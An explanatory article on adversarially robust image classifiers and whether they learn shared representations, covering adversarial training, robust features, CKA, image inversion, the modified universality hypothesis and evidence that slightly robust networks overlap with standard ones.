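# Whether analysing one robust network can reveal the representations learned by other robust networks

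## Robust networks, their representations and how two networks are compared

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "pig" or "airliner". Someone who knows the network's weights can, for nearly all such networks, cause a wrong label by altering a picture so slightly that no person would notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They call a network robust if its training makes it mostly resist such changes, and standard if it learns from unaltered pictures only.

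Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) reported in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that networks of different designs become more alike internally as they become more robust. Working out what the parts of a neural network do is slow, and researchers mostly do it one network at a time. If robust networks all learn much the same thing, analysing one of them might be enough. Whether it is depends on how robust the networks are and on what it means for two networks to have learned "the same thing".

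### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The stock illustration, which Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, reproduce in their primer on the subject, starts from a photograph of a pig. Add a faint pattern to it, and a classifier called Inception-v3 labels the near-identical result an airliner. The pattern looks like noise, but an attacker has computed it. Write x for the picture, y for its correct label, f for the network and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, within a budget:

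$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The budget is ε, and the small p indicates which norm, or measure of size, applies to the change. The two norms that matter in this field are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.

A budget ε means very little unless its norm is also given. A typical network for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, an attacker could shift every number by about 0.008, which is about two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The same budget would also allow the attacker to turn three black pixels white and leave the rest unchanged.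 An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 rules out that second change because it limits each number to a shift of four steps. But it allows every number to shift that far at once, which is a change with an ℓ2 size of about 6.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

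$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights and D is the distribution that the pictures and labels come from. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change. When ε is 0, the attacker can't change the picture, and the formula reduces to ordinary training.

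Training alternates between the two halves. For each training picture, the computer finds the small change to the pixels that would raise the loss fastest, takes a step that way, pulls the picture back if it has left the budget, and repeats. This is projected gradient descent, the standard attack. The computer then updates the weights using the altered picture in place of the original. Salman and colleagues used three attack steps per picture.

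A few such steps are not guaranteed to find the worst possible change. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several test pictures, and the losses it reached were all very close to one another. This is good evidence that the attack seldom misses a much worse change, though they acknowledge that it could miss an isolated one. Robustness is also a matter of degree. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, classified only 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

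### What robustness costs

Robust networks usually do worse on ordinary, unaltered pictures. The share of those that a network labels correctly is its clean accuracy. Salman and colleagues trained the same designs at many robustness levels, which makes the cost easy to read off. These are some of their figures for ℓ2 budgets on ImageNet, in per cent:

| ε (ℓ2) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 (4×) |
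|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.79 | 75.80 | 77.91 |
| 0.03 | 69.24 | 75.76 | 77.87 |
| 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 77.10 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 69.67 |
| 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 65.20 |

A little robustness barely reduces accuracy, but at ε = 3, ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, loses 13 percentage points, and the version four times as wide loses about 8. The ℓ∞ results show the same pattern, with ResNet-50's accuracy falling to 54.53% at ε = 8/255.

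Those networks are from 2020, and robust training has improved since, but robust networks are still less accurate than standard ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with standard networks of the same or a closely related design. The average accuracy gap ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with a small ℓ2 budget to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, its hundred-class sibling, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On ImageNet it was 8.5 points. About half the comparisons use a related design because Bunzel could not find a figure for the exact one; without them, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two robust networks beat their standard counterparts, both by 0.4 points. On the whole, then, a very robust network is a noticeably worse classifier than the networks people otherwise use, and it would not be very surprising if the two also worked differently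 inside.

### Robust and non-robust features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simple setting, and argued that it occurs because robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from standard ones. A year later, several of the same researchers defined this idea exactly, and much of the later work on robust networks uses their vocabulary.

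Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. How furry the picture is would be one. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and to keep the algebra short they suppose only two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is *useful* if it goes along with the label on average:

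$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful*, or simply robust, if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

where Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make. A *useful, non-robust* feature passes the first test and fails the second. Suppose a feature scores 0.5 on the first test. If the attacker can push y·f(x) down by 0.2 on every picture, 0.3 remains and the feature is robust. If the attacker can push it down by 0.9, the average becomes −0.4, and the feature now points to the wrong class. The verdict depends on the budget, so a feature that counts as robust at ε = 0.5 may not at ε = 3.

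Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, while adversarial training penalises reliance on features that an attacker can reverse. On this account, adversarially trained networks lose accuracy because they give up features that help on unaltered pictures. To support this claim, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture, within a small budget, until a standard network took it for some other class, and then labelled it as that class. To a person the whole collection looked mislabelled, and only non-robust features tied the pictures to their new labels. A new network trained on this collection still did well on the original test pictures.

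The account doesn't cover every adversarial example. Those who proposed it never claimed that it did, and they cite a construction by Nakkiran that doesn't exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Finding a blind spot in one network gives no reason to expect the same one in another, whereas any network might learn a useful feature because it belongs to the data.

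### A representation as a table of numbers

In a real network, the relevant features are the ones used to make the final decision. Ilyas and colleagues take these to be the activations of the penultimate layer, which feed into the linear classifier that picks the label. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also uses these activations and treats each unit of the layer as one feature.

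To compare two networks, a researcher shows both the same N pictures and records the activations of all D neurons in the chosen layer. Each network's activations form an N × D matrix R, with one row per picture and one column per neuron, which is the network's representation of those pictures. For 1,000 pictures and the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, R has 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns. The rows of the two matrices correspond because the pictures are the same, but the columns do not. Another design may have a different number of columns, and even with two copies of one design, trained from different random starts, there is no reason for the seventh column of one to correspond to the seventh column of the other.

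### The universality hypothesis

The hope that different networks learn the same things predates work on robust networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet from different random starts. Their accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. The researchers then paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated best with it. The best pairs had correlations near 1, but the worst were near 0.3, meaning that some neurons had no counterpart. They also found groups of neurons that together spanned the same subspace in two networks, although the individual neurons did not match.

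In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) hypothesise that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they call universality. A "feature" is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, and a "circuit" is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. As evidence, they found two kinds of early-layer neuron in four different network designs, from AlexNet to a residual network. One kind responds to curves, and the other responds where fine texture meets smooth background. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns simple features near the input, where agreement between networks is least surprising.

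The answer matters to interpretability researchers, who try to explain what goes on inside networks. Olah and colleagues write that if universality holds in its strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that applies to every model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few especially important networks and hope that their makers stop replacing them every year. Olah and colleagues also allow for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over between networks and others don't.

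*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that behaviour common to many networks must depend mainly on what those networks have in common, and should therefore have a simpler description than any one of them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the worry that if small networks can learn one task through wholly different circuits, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task, and finding them could become hopeless. The paper re-examines networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face, which had seemed to use such different circuits, and finds that their representations share one geometry.

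For ordinary vision networks, the best recent evidence suggests that representations are partly shared. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke the representations of 162 networks into 50 components each and scored every component by how reliably it recurs in the other networks, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect recurrence. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with about 0.84 when the analysis is rerun on the same network. In 80% of the networks, at least one component scored in the top quarter and at least one in the bottom quarter. People could make sense of nearly all the widely shared components, but only about a fifth of the least shared. The least shared components accounted for just as much of a network's representation as the widely shared ones, so a researcher who studied only the components that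 are shared and easy to interpret would miss much of the representation.

A stronger kind of universality could still hold among a restricted class of networks. Jones and colleagues proposed that it holds for robust networks, and called this the modified universality hypothesis.

### Measuring similarity with linear CKA

Since the columns of two representations do not correspond, a measure of similarity has to get by without matching neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing pictures instead. For each network, take every pair of pictures and multiply their activations together, neuron by neuron, and add up. The sum is large if the network treats the two pictures alike and negative if it treats them as opposites. Then check whether the two networks give the same pattern of sums. Centred kernel alignment,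 or CKA, puts this on a scale from 0 to 1. In its linear form, with R and R′ for the two representations,

$$\text{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\;\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the root of the sum of all squared entries. "Centred" means that each column has had its average subtracted first.

An example with four pictures and one neuron per network shows how the score behaves. Let the centred activations be (1, 1, −1, −1) in the first network and (3, 1, −1, −3) in the second. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8, which is squared to give a numerator of 64. The squared activations sum to 4 in the first network and 20 in the second, so the denominator is 4 × 20 = 80 and the score is 64/80 = 0.8. Both networks separate the first two pictures from the last two, but the second also distinguishes the pictures within each pair. If the second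 network's activations are instead (1, −1, 1, −1), the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to 0, so the score is 0. The second network then separates the first and third pictures from the second and fourth, a split that is uncorrelated with the first network's.

Linear CKA ignores scale, so doubling all the activations in one network doesn't change the score. It also ignores rotation, which matters once there is more than one neuron. Suppose one network has two neurons whose activations on four pictures are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the neurons in a second network carry the sum and the difference of those, (2, 0, 0, −2) and (0, 2, −2, 0). No neuron in one network matches a neuron in the other, and the highest correlation between them is about 0.71. But the four pictures lie in the same arrangement, turned by 45 degrees, so CKA is exactly 1. Li and colleagues had run into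 this tilted-grid situation.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that also ignores stretching fails whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test pictures, because it then generally gives every representation the same score. They also argue that stretching carries information, even though the next layer of a network could undo it, because networks from different random starts tend to have the same few directions of large variation. Linear CKA gives those directions the most weight. It could match corresponding layers in separately trained networks where earlier measures failed, and it became the usual choice. However, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) lists several known faults in it, including that a handful of inputs can dominate the score.

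### Agreement

A cruder comparison skips the inside of the network and looks at the labels that come out. Klabunde and colleagues define agreement as the share of pictures to which two networks assign the same class:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j L_{ij} = \arg\max_j L'_{ij}\big]$$

L_ij is now the first network's score for class j on picture i, and L′ holds the second network's scores. The bracket equals 1 when both networks score the same class highest, whether or not that class is correct. Two networks that each label 63% of pictures correctly, about the accuracy of ResNet-50 at ε = 3, could agree on every picture, or on as few as 26% if they never mislabelled the same one.

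Agreement and CKA can also differ because each network learns its own final classifier, which takes the representation as input. Suppose two networks both represent the four pictures as (3, 1, −1, −3). The first assigns class A to any picture with a value above 0, the second only to pictures with values above 2. Their representations are identical, so CKA is 1, but they classify the second picture differently, so agreement is 75%.

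## The case that one robust network can stand for all of them

Linear CKA measures how similarly two networks arrange a set of pictures, but it can't show why the arrangements match. The networks might respond to the same features in the pictures, or to different features that nearly always appear together. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Haydn Jones, Jacob Springer, Garrett Kenyon and Juston Moore argued that such co-occurring features had made ordinary networks look much more alike than they are. After removing this effect, they found that more robust networks were still more alike.

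Their interest in the question was partly practical. Jones wrote in RealClearScience that people who don't fully understand how a network works also don't fully understand when or why it fails, which is worrying if the network is driving a car. A measure that overstates similarity makes this worse because it encourages researchers to apply an explanation of one network to another that works differently.

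### Cat ears and cat tails

Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, a post that explains the paper, imagines two simple networks. A neuron in one fires only for cat ears, and a neuron in the other only for cat tails, so a correct explanation of the first network would be false of the second. But most photographs that show a cat's tail also show its ears, and photographs without a cat show neither. The two neurons therefore fire on nearly the same pictures, and the networks get a high CKA score although they have no feature in common.

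A made-up example shows how high the score can go. Suppose that out of 1,000 pictures, 45 show both ears and a tail, 5 show only ears, 5 show only a tail, and 945 show neither. When each network has a single neuron, linear CKA is the square of the correlation between the two neurons. The correlation here is about 0.89, so the score is 0.80.

Collecting more photographs wouldn't help, since ears and tails occur together in new photographs of cats too. The same problem arises with any features that often occur together and correlate with the class, such as Jones's other examples of eyes and ears, wings and cockpits, and tables and chairs. Switching to another of the usual measures doesn't solve the problem either because, as Jones notes, they all depend on some form of correlation between features.

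Researchers already knew that CKA can also overstate similarity when the pictures shown to the networks resemble one another. Two similar pictures tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, so even networks with little in common can arrange the pictures alike. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 50 measures, describes work by Cui and colleagues on this problem. They showed that two random networks can score higher than two networks trained for the same task, and proposed a correction for similarity between pictures. The correction doesn't address features that occur together within a single picture, such as ears and tails.

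### How image inversion separates the features

To tell a network that relies on ears from one that relies on tails, a researcher needs pictures that show only one of the two features. Such photographs are rare, and with a real network nobody knows beforehand which features to separate. Jones and colleagues avoided both problems by using image inversion, a technique that Ilyas and colleagues had used to build training sets containing only the features that matter to one chosen network.

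The researcher picks two pictures from different classes. One is the target, say a cat, and the other is the seed, say a toucan. The researcher measures how far apart the network's penultimate-layer representations of the two pictures are:

$$d(s) = \frac{\|f(s)-f(t)\|_2}{\|f(t)\|_2}$$

Here f(s) is the seed's representation and f(t) is the target's. Dividing the distance between them by the length of f(t) gives a proportion, so a value of 0.1 means the distance is a tenth of that length.

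Gradient descent then alters the seed step by step, as in an adversarial attack, but to shrink this distance rather than raise the loss. The network's weights stay fixed. In the code that Jones published with the post, which uses the same settings as the paper, the search takes 2,000 steps, moves the picture by at most 1/8 in ℓ2 distance each time, and keeps the best picture it finds. Unlike an adversarial attack, this search has no effective limit on how far the picture can move from the seed. The code sets a limit of 1,000 in ℓ2 distance, but two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels can never be more than about 388 apart.

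In the imaginary case, inverting through the tail network gives the toucan a cat's tail. The search never adds cat ears, because nothing in the tail network responds to ears, so adding them wouldn't bring the toucan's representation any closer to the cat's. When the researcher shows the altered toucan to both networks, the tail neuron fires as it did for the cat, but the ear neuron doesn't. Inverting through the ear network instead gives the toucan cat ears but no cat tail.

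The researcher repeats this for many pairs of pictures and calculates CKA on the resulting inverted images. In the example with 1,000 pictures, the tail neuron still fires for the 50 targets that had tails. The ear neuron fires only if the seed had ears, which is almost unrelated to whether the target had a tail. The score drops from 0.80 to nearly 0, as it should for two networks that share no feature. The seed has to come from a different class because a seed from the cat class would usually have ears already, and the ears and tails would still occur together.

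The method also relies on gradient descent being a local search, which starts from one picture and improves it bit by bit. Many pictures give a network almost the same representation as the target does, including the target itself. A search through all possible pictures could return the original photograph of the cat, ears included, at a distance of exactly 0. Gradient descent starts at the toucan and makes only changes that reduce the distance, so anything the network doesn't respond to should stay as it was in the seed. Ilyas and colleagues state this as an assumption, and it may not hold perfectly. For instance, ears and tails are both furry, so adding a tail's fur might also partly activate an ear detector.

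Klabunde and colleagues, who re-tested the hypothesis in 2025, show inverted images from two architectures, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161. Images from the standard networks look almost exactly like the seed, while those from the robust networks plainly contain parts of the target. When the target was a fish, inversion through either robust network added the fish's fins and texture but left out the photograph's dark background, which suggests that both networks rely mainly on the fish.

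The examples from standard networks raise a doubt about the method. If the inverted image still looks like the seed, then a faint pattern was enough to make its representation match the target's. That pattern might only exploit a flaw specific to one set of weights, and have little to do with how the network handles real photographs. Two standard networks could then score low on inverted images and still handle real photographs in the same way.

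An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues makes it unlikely that blind spots are the full explanation. They inverted the CIFAR-10 training pictures through a standard network, using seeds chosen without regard to the target's class, and gave each inverted image the target's label. Only the faint patterns added by the inversion connected the images to their labels. New networks trained on these images did well on the original test pictures, though they had almost no robustness, so the patterns must contain features that are useful on real photographs. When they used a robust network for the inversion, the new networks were both accurate and fairly robust, despite ordinary training. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the inverted one. This is some evidence, from before the Los Alamos work, that a network can learn from the features that a robust network of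 another architecture uses.

### Similarity on ordinary and inverted pictures

In this comparison, network A is used for inversion and network B is compared with it. A represents each inverted image almost as it represents the target, so its table of activations barely changes. B's table stays the same only if B also ignores everything that A ignores. A high score on inverted images therefore requires B to respond to the features that A uses, not just to arrange photographs similarly. Klabunde and colleagues call similarity measured in this way mechanistic similarity. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues published essentially the same measure at the same time in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022).

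Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet, and the figures here come from Jones's post. On ordinary validation pictures, CKA was high between every pair of architectures and averaged 0.67. It was far lower on inverted images, a drop that Klabunde and colleagues call drastic in their survey. The ear and tail networks scored 0.80 even though they had no features in common, so an average of 0.67 was not strong evidence of shared features. The new method therefore weakened the case for universality in standard networks.

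As an architecture becomes more robust, however, Jones writes that it becomes more similar to every other architecture, regardless of how robust the other one is. This is the central finding, and it is stronger because the same method, inversion, had removed much of the apparent similarity between standard networks. If robust networks had looked alike only because of features that occur together, inversion should have lowered their scores too.

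The evidence also goes beyond CKA. Jones and colleagues compared saliency maps, which record how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. As the survey by Klabunde and colleagues sets it out, the comparison for a picture x and a class c is

$$\cos\big(\,|\nabla_x O_c(x)|,\; |\nabla_x O'_c(x)|\,\big)$$

where O_c and O′_c are the scores that the two networks give to class c. The measure is the average of this over all pictures and classes, and it equals 1 if the two networks are sensitive to the same pixels in the same proportions. Because the comparison takes one picture at a time, it can distinguish ears from tails without any inversion. On a photograph of a cat, the ear network's map is bright at the ears and the tail network's map is bright at the tail, and the cosine is close to 0.

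Klabunde and colleagues have since found the central result on ImageNet too, where similarity between networks rose with robustness under three further measures. However, they dispute part of what Jones and colleagues concluded from it.

### The overlap between robust and standard networks

CKA is symmetric on a fixed set of images, but scores on inverted images can depend on which network produced them. Jones and colleagues found an asymmetric overlap of this kind between robust networks of any architecture and standard networks of many architectures. They concluded that the representations of robust and standard networks are "highly entangled".

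In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) use "overlap" to mean that patterns in the input that affect one network's features also affect another's. This effect can be lopsided. Suppose a neuron in a robust network responds to the shape of a cat's tail. A neuron in a standard network responds equally strongly to that shape and to a faint fur pattern associated with cats, and adds the two together.

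Inverting through the robust network puts the shape of the tail into the toucan picture. The robust neuron responds fully, but the standard neuron responds only in part because the faint pattern still comes from the toucan. If the shape and the pattern contribute independently to the standard neuron's response on these pictures, and their contributions vary equally, CKA is 0.5. When inverting through the standard network, the search can raise the standard neuron's activation most easily by adding the faint pattern, without changing the shape. The robust neuron then responds only to the shapes in the seed, and CKA is close to 0.

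Real networks are much messier, but this account fits how their inverted images look. Under this account, "entangled" means that standard networks use the features of robust networks, mixed in with others that robust networks don't use.

### The argument in premises

From these results Jones and colleagues drew the modified universality hypothesis. In Jones's wording, "diverse architectures will converge on a similar set of learned features" if the constraint on them is strong enough, and robustness is such a constraint. The paper makes the claim for robust networks "regardless of exact training conditions", a phrase that Klabunde and colleagues quote and that covers architecture, random start and learning settings. The hope that one network can stand for the others takes a few more steps:

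1. Training for robustness greatly restricts what a network can learn.
2. Under this restriction, networks learn similar representations whatever their architecture or random start.
3. So any one robust network is a fair sample of robust networks.
4. So analysing one robust network informs researchers about the others, and about robustness.

The experiments test premise 2. They support premise 1 indirectly, and they leave premises 3 and 4 as inferences.

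Ilyas and colleagues' account of robust and non-robust features independently supports Premise 1. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (2019) proposes using robust training to impose a prior, or built-in preference, about which features a network should learn. Jones and colleagues describe robust training as "a strong prior constraint", but they use this to explain the convergence they observed and did not measure the restriction separately.

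Such a restriction could lead to convergence. Suppose 100 features are useful for a task and each network learns 5 of them at random. Two networks will share a quarter of one feature on average. If only 8 of the 100 are robust and both networks must learn their 5 from those, they will share about 3. Networks don't learn features at random, but having fewer available still makes it harder for two networks to differ. The restriction doesn't guarantee convergence, though. Real photographs may still contain thousands of robust features, and two networks could combine the same features in different ways, so premise 2 needed an experiment.

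The experiment provides good evidence for premise 2 in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Jones and colleagues varied robustness and found that similarity rose with it, even across convolutional architectures with quite different designs. The hypothesis is much broader, covering any architecture and any task.

If premise 2 is right, architecture search, the effort to find better network designs, matters less for what networks learn. Researchers put a great deal of work into this search, partly because they assume that a different design will learn something different. Robust training would instead lead many designs to learn much the same features. Their performance could still differ. The networks that Salman and colleagues trained varied widely in accuracy at the same ε, so anyone who wants a robust classifier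 still has good reason to care about its architecture.

Premise 3 depends on how high the similarity gets. The score can rise with robustness and still remain well below 1, in which case each robust network would have a sizeable part that the others lack. The trend supports the idea that a robust network is more representative of robust networks than a standard network is of standard ones. For one robust network to stand for all of them, the remaining differences would also have to be small, or at least unimportant for what the researcher wants to explain.

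Premise 4 is the one that would save researchers work, but it has the least direct evidence. Jones and colleagues measured similarity between networks, but they didn't test whether an explanation of how one robust network recognises a fish, for example, also holds for another. High similarity makes it more likely that the explanation would carry over, particularly if it concerns features, such as a reliance on fins rather than background. Similarity is weaker evidence that an explanation about individual neurons would carry over, because CKA can be 1 for two networks with no matching neurons.

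The last part of premise 4, about robustness, rests on a separate argument. A researcher who examines a single robust network can't tell which of its features make it robust and which are accidents of its design or random initialisation. A feature that other robust networks lack can't be necessary for robustness. If robust networks converge on similar representations, few of their features are accidental, so most of what the researcher finds in one network could help explain its robustness.

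### Every other robust network, or every other network

At the end of the post, Jones writes that analysing a single robust network could reveal insight into "every other neural network". Read literally, this includes standard networks, which makes it much wider than the claim in the premises that researchers can learn about other robust networks by studying one. Jones also finds the result exciting in light of research on similarities between networks and brains, which hints at an even wider claim.

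The wide claim would be more useful, if true. Robust networks are less accurate than standard ones, so most networks people want to understand are standard. A researcher who could explain only robust networks would understand a small and rather unusual group.

By itself, the convergence of robust networks supports only the narrow claim, since robust networks could all be alike and still have nothing in common with standard networks. The wide claim depends on the overlap between the two kinds, and Jones and colleagues found evidence for it. In their results, greater robustness makes a network more similar to others at every level of robustness, including standard networks. In the example of the cat's tail, someone who studied the robust neuron would correctly conclude that the standard neuron responds to the shape of a tail.

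But they would learn nothing about the faint pattern in the fur, which accounts for half of what the standard neuron does. Non-robust features like this one also play a large part in how real standard networks classify. Springer and colleagues suggest that, beyond a certain level of robustness, a network entirely ignores many of these features. If so, the highly robust networks that resemble one another most would be poor guides to much of what happens inside a standard network.

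## The case for studying a slightly robust network instead

To learn about standard networks, it may be better to study a network that is only slightly robust. Springer and colleagues proposed this in 2021, a year before Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon proposed the modified universality hypothesis with Jones. They found that the features of slightly robust networks overlap with those of every standard network they tested, and concluded that a single slightly robust network could reveal properties common to all standard networks. "Slightly robust" here means an ε of roughly 0.03 to 1 in the ℓ2 norm on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 loses at most about 5 points of accuracy.

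### Matching two pictures in one network and comparing them in another

The test is image inversion with a limit on how far the picture may change. A computer looks for a small change δ to a starting picture y₀ that brings its representation in one network, the source F, as close as possible to that of a target picture x:

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255} \|F(x) - F(y_0+\delta)\|_2$$

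No colour value may move by more than 16 steps out of 255, so the altered picture y = y₀ + δ still looks much like y₀ to a person. The researcher then shows x and y to another network, the destination G, and calculates the cosine similarity of its two representations:

$$\cos = \frac{G(x)\cdot G(y)}{\|G(x)\|_2\,\|G(y)\|_2}$$

As with any inverted image, a high score suggests that G uses the same features as F.

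The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations are in the same proportions. CKA subtracts the average activation first, but the cosine doesn't, so unrelated pictures can look similar. For example, if a network represents two pictures as (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98, although they lie on opposite sides of their average, (10, 0). A network whose activations have a large constant part will therefore produce high cosines for almost any pair of pictures. So it makes sense to compare one destination network's scores across different sources, but not to compare scores between destination networks.

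Springer and colleagues used ten source networks, all ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had trained with ε from 0 to 5. They chose 10 target pictures and 990 starting pictures, all from different classes, which gave 9,900 pairs for each source. The twelve destination networks were all standard. Eight were convolutional and four were transformers, which relate different patches of a picture to one another. One transformer, CLIP, had learned to match pictures with captions rather than assign labels.

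### How overlap rises and then falls

These are the average cosines for six of the destinations at some of the robustness levels:

| Destination | ε = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.321 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.584 |
| NasNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.482 | 0.437 | 0.315 | 0.271 |
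| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

All twelve destinations scored higher with a slightly robust source than with a standard one. As ε increased, scores peaked at 0.1 to 0.5 for the convolutional networks and at 0.25 to 1 for the transformers, then all fell. At ε = 5, six of the eight convolutional networks scored lower than with a standard source, but all four transformers still scored higher.

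ResNet50V2 is a revised version of the source's own design, yet its score was 0.284 at ε = 0 and rose to 0.510 with a slightly robust source. Springer and colleagues infer that standard networks may not share many features even with one another. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* supports this with a related test on pictures and sounds. Inputs that match in one network are often unrecognisable to others, because many of the changes that don't affect a network's response are specific to that network.

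If networks share a representation, they should also tend to give an altered picture the same wrong label. In a separate experiment, Springer and colleagues altered 1,000 pictures until the source network assigned each one to a wrong class chosen in advance, then counted how often other networks chose that class too. With their most effective method, ResNet50V2 chose it for 15% of pictures when the source was standard and 65% when the source had an ε of 0.1. For CLIP, the share was 0.4% with the standard source, 11% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1.

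On CIFAR-10 the rise was smaller, and the cosines for all ten destinations peaked at an ε of 0.03 or 0.05. By ε = 0.5, all ten were below their values for a standard source. The peak comes at a smaller ε than on ImageNet largely because CIFAR-10 pictures are smaller. ImageNet pictures are seven times as wide and as tall, so an ℓ2 change of a given size, spread evenly, alters each number in a CIFAR-10 picture seven times as much. An ε of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to about 0.35 on ImageNet, close to where the ImageNet scores peak.

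### Entangled features

Springer, Kenyon and Melanie Mitchell suggested a reason for the overlap in an earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. Some non-robust features might respond to accidental patterns in the data that are unrelated to the object in the picture. Others might respond to a small part of something a person would recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A feature that detects only the texture isn't robust, but in real photographs the texture appears with the rest of the dog, which robust features detect. The paper describes such non-robust features as entangled with robust ones.

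To look for entangled features, the researchers trained a network on the kind of mislabelled pictures that Ilyas and colleagues devised, where only non-robust features correlate with the labels. They then tested it on pictures inverted through a robust network, where only that robust network's features should help. If the first network had learned only accidental patterns in the data, it should have done no better than guessing. It labelled 21 to 23% of the pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 24 to 31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%.

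Some robust features might have leaked into the training images, so the researchers also trained a network with labels chosen to make robust features indicate the wrong class. Relying on leaked features would then lower accuracy. The network scored 22 to 24% on the nine-class ImageNet but only 11 to 14% on CIFAR-10, so the evidence for entanglement is good on the first dataset and weak on the second. Neither result measures the proportion of non-robust features that are entangled.

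Entanglement could explain how one network can overlap with many standard networks that have little in common. Suppose a dog's appearance has ten small parts, all equally useful for recognising it, and each standard network responds to three of them at random. Two standard networks will share 0.9 parts on average, so a picture altered to suit one will contain, on average, less than a third of the parts the other responds to. A slightly robust network can't rely on just three parts, because an attacker could fake them. If it responds to all ten together, a picture altered to suit it will contain the three parts that any given standard network uses.

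Springer and colleagues suspect that the fall at higher ε occurs because very robust networks ignore too many of the features that standard networks use. In the example, a very robust network might respond only to the dog's outline. A picture altered to suit that network would gain an outline but no nose texture, so a standard network that relies on the texture would hardly respond. The best ε would then be high enough that the network doesn't rely on a few arbitrary parts, but low enough that it still responds to most parts. This is plausible, but they didn't identify which features very robust networks lose.

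Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, offer an explanation that doesn't require slightly robust networks to share more features with standard ones. It concerns the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises a network's loss fastest. They found that the match between the gradients of robust and standard networks got steadily worse as ε grew. Smoothness, meaning how little a network's gradient changes when the picture changes slightly, improved rapidly at small ε and then levelled off.

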